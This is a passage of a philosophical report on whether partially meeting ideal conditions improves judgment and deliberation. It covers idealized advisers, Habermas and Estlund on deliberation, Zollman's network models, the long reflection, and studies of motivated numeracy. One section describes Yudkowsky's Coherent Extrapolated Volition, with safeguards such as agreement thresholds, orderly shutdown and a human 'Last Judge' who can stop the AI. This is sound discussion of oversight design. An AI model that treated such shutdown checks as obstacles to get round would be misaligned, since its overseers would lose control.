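Norlin points out that these arguments count only against *full* information. If we ask instead what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing, the adviser remains recognizably her, and Rosati might agree. Rosati herself refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", under which a person is free from emotional distress and aware of the information available. If conditions like these set the standard, a modestly improved self is the right authority rather than an approximation of a better one, and further knowledge takes her past the target, as with the feature in Schwarz's example whose best attainable value was 2. But this standard still has two parts, calm and information. A woman who reads her late husband's letters in the week of his funeral gains information and loses calm, and the standard doesn't determine whether she is now closer to meeting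 it.

### Copying a better self and taking its advice

So far this report has treated the ideal self as someone whose wishes carry authority. Imitating that self can go wrong, as an example from Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) shows. A squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Michael Smith returned to the case in *Internal Reasons* (1995). If the player were fully rational, he would be calm and would walk over to shake hands. If the actual player tries this, he will get within reach of his opponent and hit him, so he had better leave the court.

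The handshake is good only if the person is calm. Someone who shakes hands without being calm copies one feature of the ideal but lacks another that the first needs to be valuable, like the patient who takes the heart pill without the second pill.

Smith solves this by treating the ideal self as an adviser rather than an example. The calm, rational player would want the angry player, given how angry he is, to leave. Railton's definition already has this form, since it concerns what the informed person would want *himself* to want in his present situation. The adviser takes the player's faults as part of the circumstances, so the advice can include countervailing deviations. For example, she might tell the civil servant not to look at brochures for houses by the sea, even though she has looked at all of them herself.

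Full-information accounts like Railton's and Smith's do not imply that people should get as much information as they can, or that they should behave as their ideal selves would. The objection that imitating one's ideal self backfires therefore does not apply to them.

But the solution works because the adviser is fully idealized. She knows exactly how the player will react, and her own wishes are as they should be. An actual player can consult only an adviser he makes up on the spot, who is probably not fully idealized. Such an adviser might have one, both or neither of two qualities: calm, and knowledge of what the player will do if he gets close to his opponent.

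| What the adviser has | What she recommends | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Storm off without a word | The player is rude and nobody gets hurt |
| Calm | Shake hands | He hits his opponent |
| Knowledge of how he will react | Walk over to him | He hits his opponent |
| Both | Leave now and apologize tomorrow | Nobody gets hurt and the two play again |

The calm adviser without knowledge assumes that the player will be as calm as she is, so she advises him to do what she would do. The adviser who has the knowledge but is still furious sees what will happen if the player walks over, and wants it to happen. Either improvement alone leads to a blow that the unimproved adviser would have avoided by being rude. This has the same structure as the polluting paint monopoly.

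The adviser in the example wants a fight, and most people's improved selves are probably better than that. A player who calms down a little and has some idea of his own temper will usually give himself good advice, and the table shows only that partial improvement can fail in this way. Still, the adviser's own defects can distort the advice. In the civil servant's case, nobody has offered the adviser a bribe, so she would not be tempted to take one herself. But if she had pictured the house by the sea and not the people on the bridge, she might well want him to have the house.

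The player could check his imagined adviser's advice by asking what a calm version of himself would think of it. But he would have to imagine this second adviser too, who would also have gaps. The check is useful if the two advisers have different gaps, but if their gaps come from the same blind spot in the player, they will agree and both be wrong.

### Idealizations that disagree

Carlsmith thinks that even complete idealization may not yield a single adviser. He pictures the being that "full information" would require, with a brain the size of a galaxy, and imagines that it grew out of him through some process of learning and enhancement. It shows him its favourite world, full of intricate patterns of light that it can't explain to him, and warns him that creating a field of happy puppies instead would be an absurdly serious mistake. The being may have understood something that matters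 to him, or it may have become a stranger. By definition, he would agree with it if he went through the process that produced it, but the same would be true of many other processes.

In a more ordinary case, a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, but altruists regularly become egoists after reading it. One altruist learns that it would have this effect on her. If her idealized self has read everything, it has read the novel. Before reading it, she would say that it had corrupted people, but afterward she would say that it had opened her eyes. Carlsmith also thinks that the order in which she reads things might matter.

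The person's present attitudes could determine which process of idealization counts. But she may be as torn about that as about everything else. This view would also imply that she can't be mistaken about the process, though people do revise their views about how to reflect when they see where it leads. Her idealized attitudes could determine the process instead, but this is circular, and a process passes the test too easily if it only needs the approval of the person it produces. Someone hypnotized into devoting herself to maximizing paperclips might be grateful to the hypnotist.

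Carlsmith's most practical response is to look for what the candidate idealized selves have in common. None of those he finds remotely plausible would devote its resources to eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so, even if they disagree about many other things. He also thinks it may be right to prefer the world any of them would create to the one he would create without reflecting further.

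This works for bricks, but as a defence of partial idealization it assumes that each candidate is a better guide than the unimproved person, which is the point in dispute. Agreement among the candidates is also weaker evidence when they share a fault. If a hundred versions of a committee member had each read the four hundred pages in a different order, but all still looked down on the harbour, most would probably agree about the clinic.

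Carlsmith sometimes trusts a less idealized version of himself more than a more idealized one. He sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that has endless patience and can travel anywhere in space and time, but is not much smarter than he is and cannot modify its own mind. He says he trusts it more because it is so ordinary. When he imagines the ghost copying itself and founding a civilization, he is inclined to defer to it early on, but less so as it becomes harder to understand. He concludes that no counterfactual self has binding authority over anyone, and that people must ultimately choose which of these imagined selves to listen to and how much.

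This is one person's report of whom he would trust, and others may differ, but it explains why someone might deliberately stop short of full idealization. Still, freely choosing an adviser doesn't make its advice good by the chooser's own standards. The squash player picks a calm adviser because he expects calm to improve the advice, and he can be wrong about that.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

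In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a standard of this kind for humanity as a whole. A powerful AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together", rather than have its programmers write in their own values. It would act where those extrapolated wishes agree, and would extrapolate and interpret them as people would wish.

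The early clauses resemble the conditions of reflection. *Knew more* is about information. If a man asks for box A because he mistakenly believes it contains a diamond, and the diamond is in box B, then in the relevant sense he wants box B. *Thought faster* is about reasoning. Yudkowsky's example is someone with a complicated scheme for getting a banana, who would find a much simpler one after another week's thought. *Were more the people we wished we were* covers cases like Harriet's, in which someone has a desire she would rather not have. *Had grown up farther together* adds people's influence on one another, since Yudkowsky did not want the AI to predict what each of us would become after thinking alone in a cell.

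One of the two remaining clauses specifies which wishes the AI may act on, and the other lets the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates choose the method of extrapolation.

If an AI carried out only the *knew more* clause, it would ask what people would want if they had the facts but kept their present characters. In a town where neighbours are still on speaking terms after a civil war because nobody knows who informed on whom, full knowledge might make people want revenge. Adding *thought faster* would help them plan it better. The third clause might remove the wish, if the townspeople would rather not be vengeful. But that clause is also risky on its own, because the person someone wishes to be depends on what he now believes. A soldier who has been told that the enemy are barely human may wish that he felt less pity. An AI that made him more the man he wished to be, without correcting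 the belief, would take away his pity, the thing most likely to restrain him.

Yudkowsky proposed safeguards that could catch some failures of this kind. Disagreement is supposed to block the AI from acting more easily than agreement can license it to act, and the more narrowly an action would steer the future, the more agreement it needs. The AI also has to account for spread (how uncertain its extrapolation is), muddle (how much a person's extrapolated wishes conflict with one another) and distance (how hard it would be to explain those wishes to the person as she is now). The man with the diamond is a short distance from his extrapolated wish, because one sentence would convince him, while Carlsmith is a very long distance from his galaxy-sized descendant.

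Requiring agreement protects strongly against errors that people make independently. Suppose that the AI acts only if 70 per cent of a thousand extrapolated people want something, and that each has a 40 per cent chance of mistakenly wanting it. If the mistakes are independent, about 400 people will make them, and the chance of reaching 700 is practically zero. If they all have the same cause, which has a 40 per cent chance of being present and misleads everyone when it is, the AI will act on the mistaken wish 40 per cent of the time. An AI that leaves out a clause of the idealization leaves it out for everybody, so the errors from partial implementation are likely to be shared, and the agreement test protects least against shared errors.

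As a further safeguard, if the extrapolated people would not want their extrapolated wishes put into effect, the AI is to replace its procedure with one they would prefer, or shut down in an orderly way. This helps if the extrapolation is good enough for them to see its flaws. But the townspeople who know who the informers were, and are otherwise unchanged, may be satisfied with a procedure that gives them revenge.

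Yudkowsky also considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome once and either let the AI go ahead or turn it off, without being able to edit the result. The judge would have ordinary human limits, and might stop something excellent because it looked strange or approve something terrible because it looked pleasant. But these mistakes of ordinary deliberation are unlikely to match those of a half-finished extrapolation. For example, a judge who had not learned the informers' names might be appalled at what the town now wanted.

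Yudkowsky later became more cautious about when to attempt the proposal. On Arbital, he presents it as something for developers who already trust their ability to aim an AI at a very complicated target, and he recommends giving the first powerful systems much more limited tasks. By this advice, developers who could implement only the easier clauses would do better not to attempt the proposal at all.

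## Group deliberation that meets only some ideal conditions

People who distrust their imagined advisers can talk to real people instead, which Habermas thought was necessary. As Estlund reports in *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation* (2006), Habermas denies that a philosopher can credibly claim to know what an ideal discussion would conclude without an actual one. But actual discussions always fall short of the ideal, and the further they fall short, the more the philosopher has to rely on their own outlook to judge what an ideal discussion would conclude.

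The ideal is the "ideal speech situation". Everyone whom a decision affects, or someone standing in for them, has an equal say. Prejudice, wealth, power and dishonesty make no difference, so people change their minds only because of the "forceless force" of the better argument. A law is legitimate if everyone could have agreed to it in such a discussion. (Habermas's ideal for practical questions differs slightly from the one in his general account of truth, but the phrase has stuck to both.)

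### A little discussion

Many of Habermas's followers would say that a society gains by moving partway toward ideal deliberation. The Norwegian theorist Jon Elster doubts this in *The Market and the Forum* (1986), although he sympathizes with most of the theory. He explains that public discussion should help because a person who speaks in public cannot defend a plan merely by saying that it would benefit her. She has to appeal to the common good, and someone who does this for long enough will probably come to mean it.

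Elster replies that acting as if we already lived in the good society does not necessarily bring us closer to it. He quotes Lipsey and Lancaster, who deny that a situation which meets more of the optimum conditions is necessarily, "or is even likely to be", better than one which meets fewer. Their proof does not establish the claim about likelihood, and it does not cover conditions such as honesty and equal voice, so Elster's own examples support him better than the quotation does.

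A little discussion can be worse than none if it makes some people, but not all, care about the common good. Suppose a town's two districts, the harbour and the hill, have to divide 100 units of road money, and the harbour's roads are bad enough that it should get 60. If each district's representatives fight for their own side, they reach a deadlock and take 50 each. If discussion makes them all public-spirited, they agree on 60 for the harbour and 40 for the hill. But if it changes only the harbour's representatives, they will give way whenever the hill's representatives appeal to the town's interests, while the hill's representatives will never give way. The harbour might end up with 30. The harm arises because only one side improved. If both had become a little more public-spirited, neither could have exploited the other.

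Other worries of Elster's concern conditions that get in each other's way. Demanding discussions attract people with time and confidence, who come disproportionately from the privileged part of the population, and some of them want power more than they care about the issues. Better discussion can therefore mean a less equal voice. Talking can also give people the same mistake. The errors of selfish voters may partly cancel, whereas a group that has talked itself into a mistake makes it all at once. (Elster adds that it would be "excessively stupid" to rely on vices cancelling as a general rule.)

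Banning selfish arguments may not remove selfish motives either. There are usually several ways to serve the common good, and each gives some group an extra benefit. Members of that group may sincerely adopt an economic theory on which their favourite plan is the only one that would work. Elster gives the example of the theories behind the early Reagan administration. Such people meet the requirement to argue for the common good, much as the clinic committee met the requirement to read the file.

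Elster concludes that something like "irony, eloquence or propaganda" might be needed to reach a society in which free discussion is possible. He is uneasy about this, because bad means can corrupt the end they serve. But means modeled on the end can also lead away from it, and he leaves open how much room there is between these two dangers.

### Departures that offset other departures

Thirteen years before he criticized the Superset principle, Estlund tried to say when such means are justified. He accepts an ideal much like Habermas's but rejects the "mirroring doctrine" that real discussions should resemble the ideal as far as possible. He proposes using the ideal as a template. We compare a real debate with it to find where the debate departs from it, then ask what would bring the conclusion closer to the one ideal discussion would have reached. Sometimes the answer is another departure,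 which Estlund calls a countervailing deviation.

Estlund's argument depends on a distinction between duties that hold whatever other people do and duties that hold only when enough other people comply. The duty not to torture people for fun always holds, but the duty to drive on the right in the United States lapses if most people there are driving on the left, and the duty not to interrupt probably lapses in a room where everybody interrupts. Estlund thinks the duties of civility in politics are also of the second kind. When other people stop complying, such a duty is replaced by whatever rule would now serve the same purpose.

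Part of that purpose is to find the truth. Calm exchange is valuable because it lets the better reasons win, but if money has already given one view more support than its reasons deserve, staying calm leaves that advantage in place. Herbert Marcuse, an older member of the Frankfurt School of social theory, to which Habermas also belongs, had argued similarly that tolerance helps a society find the truth only under certain conditions. He thought modern America did not meet them because the owners of capital had too much control over public discussion. Marcuse was willing to suppress dominant views, whereas Estlund mostly prefers to add force to the views that power has kept out, though he allows in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that either remedy may sometimes be right.

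Estlund allows only people whose view is not getting its due hearing to use the wider standard. Their response must be proportionate to the interference they face, and they may not drive the opposing view out of public awareness. He wants countervailing force to recover only the tendency to reach the results that ideal deliberation would reach, not the ideal itself. If you hold a gun to my head and I hold one to yours, your threat distorts our conversation less than it did before, but the conversation is still far from ideal speech.

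How much deviation Estlund allows depends on the setting. A publisher who prints only his friends' poems, or a film-maker who changes people's outlook by working on their emotions, breaks the rules of ideal discussion, but society would be worse off without them. On Estlund's reading, Habermas himself wants a "wild" public sphere because it produces ideas that a well-ordered one would not. In ordinary politics, such as campaigns and demonstrations, Estlund thinks people should use the ideal to detect distortions and may depart from it to offset them. In courts and legislatures, he wants people to keep to the manners of the ideal, because the boundaries are clear, the public can watch the participants and punish bad behaviour, and anyone who loses out can continue the argument elsewhere. For example, if a rich farm lobby has bought support for subsidies, its opponents may not play recordings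 of cash registers and mooing cattle in the chamber, but they may do so in the street.

*Democratic Authority* adds a case in which nobody misbehaves. Ideal discussion gives everyone unlimited and equal opportunity to contribute, but real politics cannot make that opportunity unlimited. Estlund argues that it may then be better to give up some equality too. In his example, a city has 200,000 voters, and the most that everyone could equally contribute to campaigns is $5. The government sells vouchers, each worth $50 to a campaign, at prices that rise from $50 for a person's first to $469 for her fifth, and it shares the profit among the voters who buy none. On Estlund's assumptions about sales, 5 per cent of voters buy at least one voucher, and everyone else gets a free voucher worth $14. The smallest contribution rises from $5 to $19, the largest is $255, and the total rises from $1 million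 to about $5.1 million.

Everyone has more input than before, so a rule requiring equality would be levelling down. Estlund admits that he has no basis for saying whether decisions would improve on balance. The buyers would direct about 30 per cent of the money instead of 5 per cent, and more campaigning helps only if campaigns inform people. The four hundred pages are a reason not to assume that they do.

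### A meeting with a rigged agenda

Suppose the town holds a two-hour public meeting about the clinic, and supporters of the hill control the agenda. They give their own case 90 minutes and the harbour's 30. The harbour has the better case, so a minute of orderly argument for it moves the audience by 3 points, while a minute for the hill moves it by 2. With an hour each, the harbour would win by 180 points to 120. With the rigged agenda, it loses by 180 to 90.

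The harbour's supporters could accept this politely, as the mirroring doctrine seems to require, or they could shout from the floor during 40 of the hill's 90 minutes. If a shouted minute counts for half an orderly one, shouting gives each side the equivalent of 50 orderly minutes, and the harbour wins by 150 to 100. This meeting resembles the ideal less than the polite one did, but it reaches the ideal result. If the two strengths were reversed, the hill would win by the same margin. So in this model, the shouting makes the result depend on the merits again.

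Estlund might not approve, however, because a town meeting is one of the formal settings in which he wants strict civility. He would probably have the harbour's supporters protest outside with leaflets and a loudspeaker. That works for the farm subsidies, because the representatives will hear the protest before they vote. It works less well for an agenda, because the residents may learn what is on it only when they sit down. The public is also less able to punish a rigged agenda than a rude speech, because it seldom sees what the chair left out. Estlund requires civility in formal politics "at least when things have not gone too badly wrong", and he leaves the precise limits open. I think things have gone too badly wrong if the chair drops the harbour's case altogether, but not if the chair gives it 50 minutes instead of 60.

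The harbour's supporters could justify their shouting by comparing speaking times, but most public debates are not timed. Critics accuse Marcuse of presuming to know what a fair discussion would conclude. Estlund answers that Marcuse is best read as wanting to repair the process, so that we would again have some reason to trust its conclusions. This answer is good when we can see the imbalance without taking sides. But Estlund's licence covers views that lack their *due* hearing, and a hopeless view is not due half the time. To judge what hearing a view is due, we need some idea of its merits, and people tend to overrate the merits of their own views.

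They may also notice only the distortions that hurt them. Suppose the hill controls the agenda and the town's only newspaper campaigns for the harbour. If these advantages roughly cancel, and the harbour's supporters in good faith notice and offset only the rigged agenda, they will tilt the debate in their favour. Like the council that corrected for the touching photograph but not for distance, they would have removed one of two compensating errors.

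If the hill's supporters shout back just as loudly and the whole meeting becomes noise, each side gets 60 minutes at half value. The harbour still wins, by 90 to 60, although everyone has learned less. If the hill has twice as many people in the hall, it gets 80 noisy minutes to the harbour's 40 and wins by 80 to 60. Retaliation therefore spoils the result when the two sides are unequal in strength, which is when a countervailing deviation was needed in the first place.

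Estlund points out that civil disobedience also risks escalation and that we do not reject it for that reason. People have to weigh the risk each time. But someone who openly breaks a law and accepts the penalty is discouraged from going further, while a heckler usually faces no penalty. Replies are also hard to keep proportionate. If each side sees the other's last disruption as a quarter larger than it was, and answers what it sees, the tenth reply will be about nine times the size of the original offence. Estlund's argument seems strongest when the imbalance is visible, the response is limited and the opponent can't easily outdo it. Without these conditions, his rule permits both sides to do what they already wanted to do.

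### Different conditions in different places

If activity outside a deliberative chamber can make up for what the chamber lacks, perhaps no single body has to meet all the conditions. In *Sequencing Deliberative Moments*, Goodin (2005) develops this idea into a general model of "distributed" deliberation, in which different agents play different parts. He suggests that it might be "good enough" if each deliberative virtue appears at some stage. The usual picture instead treats a whole society like one mind, which has to be informed, fair and open to everyone at the same time.

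For the clinic, a panel of doctors might gather the evidence, an open meeting might give every resident equal time to speak, and the council might then defend its choice in public. The doctors would be well informed but unrepresentative, and the residents would have an equal voice but little information. If each condition contributed independently of the others, it would not matter that different groups met different conditions.

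But each body works with what the previous one passes on. Suppose there are several possible sites, and the residents would choose the best one 45 per cent of the time on their own. With a shortlist and a report from the doctors, they would choose the best site on the list 80 per cent of the time. But the doctors share the committee's contempt for the harbour and leave it off the list half the time. The town then chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time when another site is best, but only 40 per cent of the time when the harbour is best, which is worse than the residents would do without the doctors. The sequence improves decisions on average but makes them worse for the people whom the town was already treating unfairly. Equal time at the open meeting can't help them, because nobody can vote for a site that isn't on the list.

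The town could let the meeting put sites back on the list. This would weaken the interaction but not remove it, since the doctors would still have shaped what everyone is talking about. Goodin himself later remarked that a conversation's outcome "depends upon the sequence of conversational moves, particularly those early in the conversation" (quoted in Equality by Lot's *Problems with Deliberative and Allotted Decision-Making*, 2012).

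The article's subtitle refers to the Pólya urn, a standard model of such processes. An urn starts with one red and one blue ball. One ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour, and this is repeated. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it may settle at any value. If the first ball drawn is red, red has a three in four chance of ending up in the majority, and if the first three are red, the chance is fifteen in sixteen. By the thousandth draw, a single ball makes almost no difference. If remarks in a debate prompt similar remarks in this way, a fair-minded body will achieve much more by speaking first than by speaking last.

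The urn model overstates the influence of early arguments, because a late argument, unlike a late ball, can be good enough to change people's minds. Still, it suggests that Goodin's model needs a rule about order. The clinic committee was safe if the council reduced its own bias before sending the committee the file. Similarly, in a chain of bodies, the least biased should probably decide what the others discuss.

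### Groups that share all their evidence

Someone also has to decide who hears what within a group. In ideal discussion everyone hears everything, but the philosopher Kevin Zollman shows in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* that this can have drawbacks even when participants are honest and competent.

He imagines four medical researchers who are 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent confident that a new treatment is better than the old one. Each works on the treatment she thinks better, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both tests come out slightly against it, which has a 16 per cent chance of happening. If all four share the results and update correctly, their confidence falls to 18, 30, 32 and 46 per cent, so they all prefer the old treatment. Doctors already understand that treatment well, so working on it teaches the researchers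 nothing about the new one, and they never return to it. If the most confident researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, she would still have been about 56 per cent confident and would have tested the new treatment again.

Zollman's simulations, which build on a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, repeat this scenario with random starting opinions. Each simulated researcher tries the option she thinks best and updates on her own results and those of the colleagues she can see. A run ends when everyone has abandoned the better option or when everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure of it. Zollman ran each arrangement 10,000 times. Researchers in a ring, who each saw only two neighbours, found the better option most often. Those who all saw one another did worst, and a ring with one member whom everybody saw fell in between. He then tried every possible network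 of three to six researchers and found that groups succeeded less often as the share of possible connections in use rose. But when fully connected groups did succeed, they did so much sooner than less connected ones.

An unlucky result spreads quickly through a fully connected group. After a disappointing round, about four times as many people changed their approach in a highly connected network as in a sparse one. When only one person was still testing the better option, she was almost three times as likely to give up in the next round.

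This does not contradict Good's theorem. A researcher who sees more results makes a better choice for herself on the next round, but her choice also determines what evidence the rest of the group will get, and she has no reason to take this into account. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes exploration as a kind of public good that individuals tend to undersupply. Sharing all results and being willing to keep testing unpromising options therefore seem to be complementary conditions, and a group that meets only the first may do worse than a group that meets neither.

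Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that the advantage of sparse networks does not survive changes in the model's parameters. Zollman accepts in a 2025 survey that the advantage depends on how hard the problem is. If the new treatment is much better than the old one, even a lone researcher will soon find out, and limiting communication only wastes time. When the options are close or the results are noisy, diversity helps, and some groups in laboratory experiments have also done better with less sharing. Modellers have found that stubborn initial opinions, ignoring certain colleagues and even confirmation bias can also keep a minority approach alive. An ideal discussion would remove these faults, yet they can make up for the effect of sharing everything. They can also slow a group down and split it into camps.

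Limiting communication in the wrong way can be just as harmful. Zollman's survey describes an experiment in which people draw marbles from a bag and announce in turn whether they think it holds more red or more blue. They hear the earlier announcements but don't see the marbles others drew. Suppose three people have said "red" and you then draw two blue marbles and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two red, which is enough to balance or outweigh your own draw, so you say "red" as well. The second and third may have drawn exactly what you did and reasoned the same way. The four of you could then have drawn seven blue marbles and five red, and all said "red".

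Everyone in this example is rational, but the participants shared only their conclusions, and the group would have done better if they had also shared their evidence. A public debate in which people mostly learn who is on which side may be closer to this example than to Zollman's ring.

### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal for real deliberation involves all of humanity. According to EA Forum's *Long reflection*, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, among others, have argued that humanity should first eliminate existential risks, which threaten its whole future, or reduce them to an acceptable level. They say it should then spend a considerable time working out what is valuable before starting any irreversible project on a cosmic scale. Estimates of how long this reflection would take range from centuries to a million years. *For A Deep Reflection*, a more recent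 paper, defends the idea on the grounds that these decisions could settle the fate of vast numbers of conscious beings across a trillion years.

More recent statements put less weight on a single long period of thought. In a 2026 essay for Forethought, a research group, MacAskill complains that almost nobody has described what should follow the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a transitional society that is already on track for something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. *The Last Step*, a commentary on his views, lists viatopia's features as low existential risk, many flourishing moral viewpoints, many futures still open, and decisions made through reflective processes.

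If we define viatopia as a society that is on track, approximation is not a problem, because a society that resembles viatopia but is heading somewhere bad doesn't count. But this definition gives little help in recognizing a viatopia. The list of features does help, but a society could have some of them without the others, so we again have to ask whether low risk and a great deal of time would be an improvement if the other features lagged behind.

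By design, safety and time would come first. Information would probably follow, since centuries of science should produce a lot of it. I would expect freedom from bias and equal voice to lag behind. Time alone does not make people fair, and safety may make their voices less equal, because stopping anyone from starting an irreversible project would require an authority with the power to intervene everywhere for as long as the reflection lasted. Ideal speech excludes that sort of power. Elster raised a smaller version of this problem when he asked how rules that protect people from irrational behaviour could avoid becoming prisons.

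In the clinic model, even unlimited documents did not make up for a strong enough bias, which suggests why it matters that bias would lag. Ten thousand years of argument is close to an unlimited supply of documents. If a strong bias against some kind of being stayed fixed throughout, a long reflection might only make humanity more certain of its mistake. But biases change over centuries, and some people think argument weakens them. The case for a long reflection depends heavily on whether those people are right.

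Advocates can reply that a long reflection puts off irreversible decisions, so it can pass through bad intermediate stages without acting on them. The town with the polluting paint monopoly, by contrast, suffered from each partial reform immediately. This reply answers much of the worry, but only if people can recover from the bad stages. In Zollman's simulations, the lasting harm came when the last researcher stopped testing the better option. A moral view might disappear in a similar way if it needed people to live by it and develop its arguments, and everyone gave it up after a few bad centuries. Moral ideas are easier to revive than drug trials because someone can always find them in a library, though few people look for arguments they have learned to find ridiculous.

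This is a reason to keep the participants partly separate. Sparsely connected groups are slow, but that matters little in a process that can take thousands of years. The viatopian hope that many moral viewpoints will flourish is another reason for this. A shared source of advice could undermine the separation. Wiblin's summary of an interview with MacAskill includes the suggestion to train AI systems to help users reflect on their values, and reports that MacAskill would rather give such systems broadly prosocial drives than have them promote a particular moral view. But if most people reflected with the help of a few similar systems, communities that never spoke to each other might still make the same mistakes at the same time.

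The economist Robin Hanson thinks the long reflection is a mistake. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he warns that people would get used to a static world of discussing values and come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. He also thinks that preventing practically all irreversible change for centuries is inconsistent with anything like the world we know.

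A simple calculation supports the worry about vetoes. Suppose that a hundred nations must all consent to end the reflection, and that each has a 95 per cent chance of consenting in any century, independently of the others. All of them consent in about 0.6 per cent of centuries, so a reflection that nearly everyone wants to end will last for another 17,000 years on average. Requiring only a simple majority creates the opposite problem. If a mistaken majority has a 1 per cent chance of forming in any century, there is a 63 per cent chance that the reflection will end too soon within ten thousand years. Under that rule, a longer reflection gives people more time to think but also makes a premature end more likely.

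*The Last Step* reports that MacAskill favours explicitly temporary commitments, which keep options open and allow more time. If these lapsed unless people renewed them, a small group could no longer prolong the reflection by refusing to agree to its end, but it might be able to end it by refusing to renew. Whether ending reflection too early is worse than prolonging it depends on how much a premature decision would lose. According to Brobin's (2026) *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill argues that the best possible future is probably a very narrow target. If so, humanity would probably miss it by stopping early, but would also never reach it if the discussion went on forever.

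## Experiments on improving one condition at a time

The case for a long reflection depends partly on whether argument weakens people's biases or only gives people more ways to defend them. Nobody can test this over ten thousand years, but researchers have improved one condition of reflection for an hour or a weekend, or compared people who already differ in that condition. Many of these studies concern politics, because partisans usually want a particular answer and researchers can sometimes check which answer is right.

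### Knowledge and skill among partisans

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They also tested the respondents' knowledge of basic science and their numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. The people with the best scores were very slightly less worried than the others, though they should have been the most worried if ignorance explained public indifference.

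Worldview mattered much more. People who respect rank and dislike collective interference with individuals rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average, while people with the opposite outlook rated it at 7.4. Higher scores went with less concern in the first group and more concern in the second, so the gap between the groups was widest among the members who knew most. The same happened with nuclear power.

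Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that a worker at an Oklahoma City oil refinery who worries about the climate may lose his friends, while his opinion has no effect on the climate. If he knows more science, he has more ways to explain away the evidence. However, the correlations within the two groups were only −0.12 and 0.08, so scores accounted for about one per cent of the variation in concern. A survey also cannot show that knowledge caused the disagreement.

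To test the explanation more directly, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a table of results to interpret. In one version, 223 patients who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse. Among patients who did not use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Many people notice that 223 is more than 75, or more than 107, and conclude that the cream works. But 25 per cent of the treated patients got worse, compared with only 16 per cent of the others. Other subjects saw the same numbers in a table about crime in cities with and without a ban on concealed handguns. The experimenters swapped the column headings at random, so the correct answer sometimes favoured the ban and sometimes counted against it.

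Fifty-nine per cent of subjects got the answer wrong. Those in the top tenth for numeracy were right 75 per cent of the time about the cream but 57 per cent of the time about handguns. On handguns, partisans were more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics, by 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and 45 points among people with high numeracy. The 20-point difference between these gaps had a margin of error of 16 points.

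In these figures, numeracy helped people when the correct answer suited them and did little when it did not, so average accuracy still rose, and there is no evidence that it made anyone worse at the task. Numeracy and freedom from bias are therefore complementary. A town with equal numbers on each side would gain from better arithmetic even as its residents disagreed more. The danger is greater where everyone leans the same way. If the clinic committee's members became better at reading only the tables that count against the harbour, they would resemble the committee that skipped one side of the file in the worked model, where a longer file did harm.

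Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for the same pattern on other subjects. Using the 2006 and 2010 General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans, they tested whether political and religious divisions on six issues varied with general education, science courses and science literacy. Of the 36 combinations of issue, type of identity and measure of education, 16 showed a significantly wider gap among the better educated, and none showed a significantly narrower one. All 16 concerned stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution or climate change, though the climate results rest on only 141 people. Nanotechnology and genetically modified food, which were controversial but had not become tied to political identity, showed no such pattern.

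People with higher science literacy were nevertheless more likely to accept the scientific consensus on the Big Bang, evolution and nanotechnology. A condition can therefore improve beliefs on average while widening the gap between groups, so polarization alone doesn't prove that it backfired. People who trusted scientists more were more likely to accept the consensus on every issue, and Drummond and Fischhoff found no significant evidence that the effect of trust depended on education or identity. Trust therefore seems closer to separable than education does.

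Drummond and Fischhoff leave open whether education causes the gaps. Better-educated people may be better at defending what they already think, or may know which side their party has taken. Education might also increase people's confidence faster than their knowledge. This last explanation fits earlier findings that people who merely believe they know a lot about science are also more polarized.

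### The replications

Other researchers have repeated the experiment with the tables, usually without finding the effect of numeracy. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand's *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023) counts one independent success, six failures and three mixed results. The success is Nurse and Grant's *I'll See It When I Believe It* (2019), which used Australian subjects and data about the risks of climate change. One of the failures, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues' *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), found biased readings of data about immigration among 746 Western Europeans, but no greater polarization among the highly numerate. In another, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 people interpreted tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well.

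Kahan and Peters replied that small samples of easily recruited volunteers might not contain enough typical citizens. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, twice the size of the original sample. They first checked with one of the original authors that the panel would meet this objection. They registered their plan in advance, kept the numbers from the original table, and tested health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes as well as gun control.

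Partisans were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics. But numeracy now helped almost equally whether the answer was unwelcome or welcome (the slopes were 0.110 and 0.111). On gun control alone, the partisan gap was smaller among people with above-average numeracy (about 2 points) than among those with below-average numeracy (about 19), although this difference could have been chance. Overall, numeracy was nearly unrelated to partisan bias in that sample.

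Evidence from other tasks is similar. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* tested whether people who score well on a test of reflective thinking are more inclined to believe statements that suit their party. The estimated probability of such a link was 92 per cent, below the 95 per cent threshold set in advance, so the paper reported no reliable link.

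The failed replications undermine the claim that skilled partisans use their skill to protect their identity. Surveys still show that educated partisans disagree more about evolution and climate change, and what people already believed may explain this instead.

### More time to think

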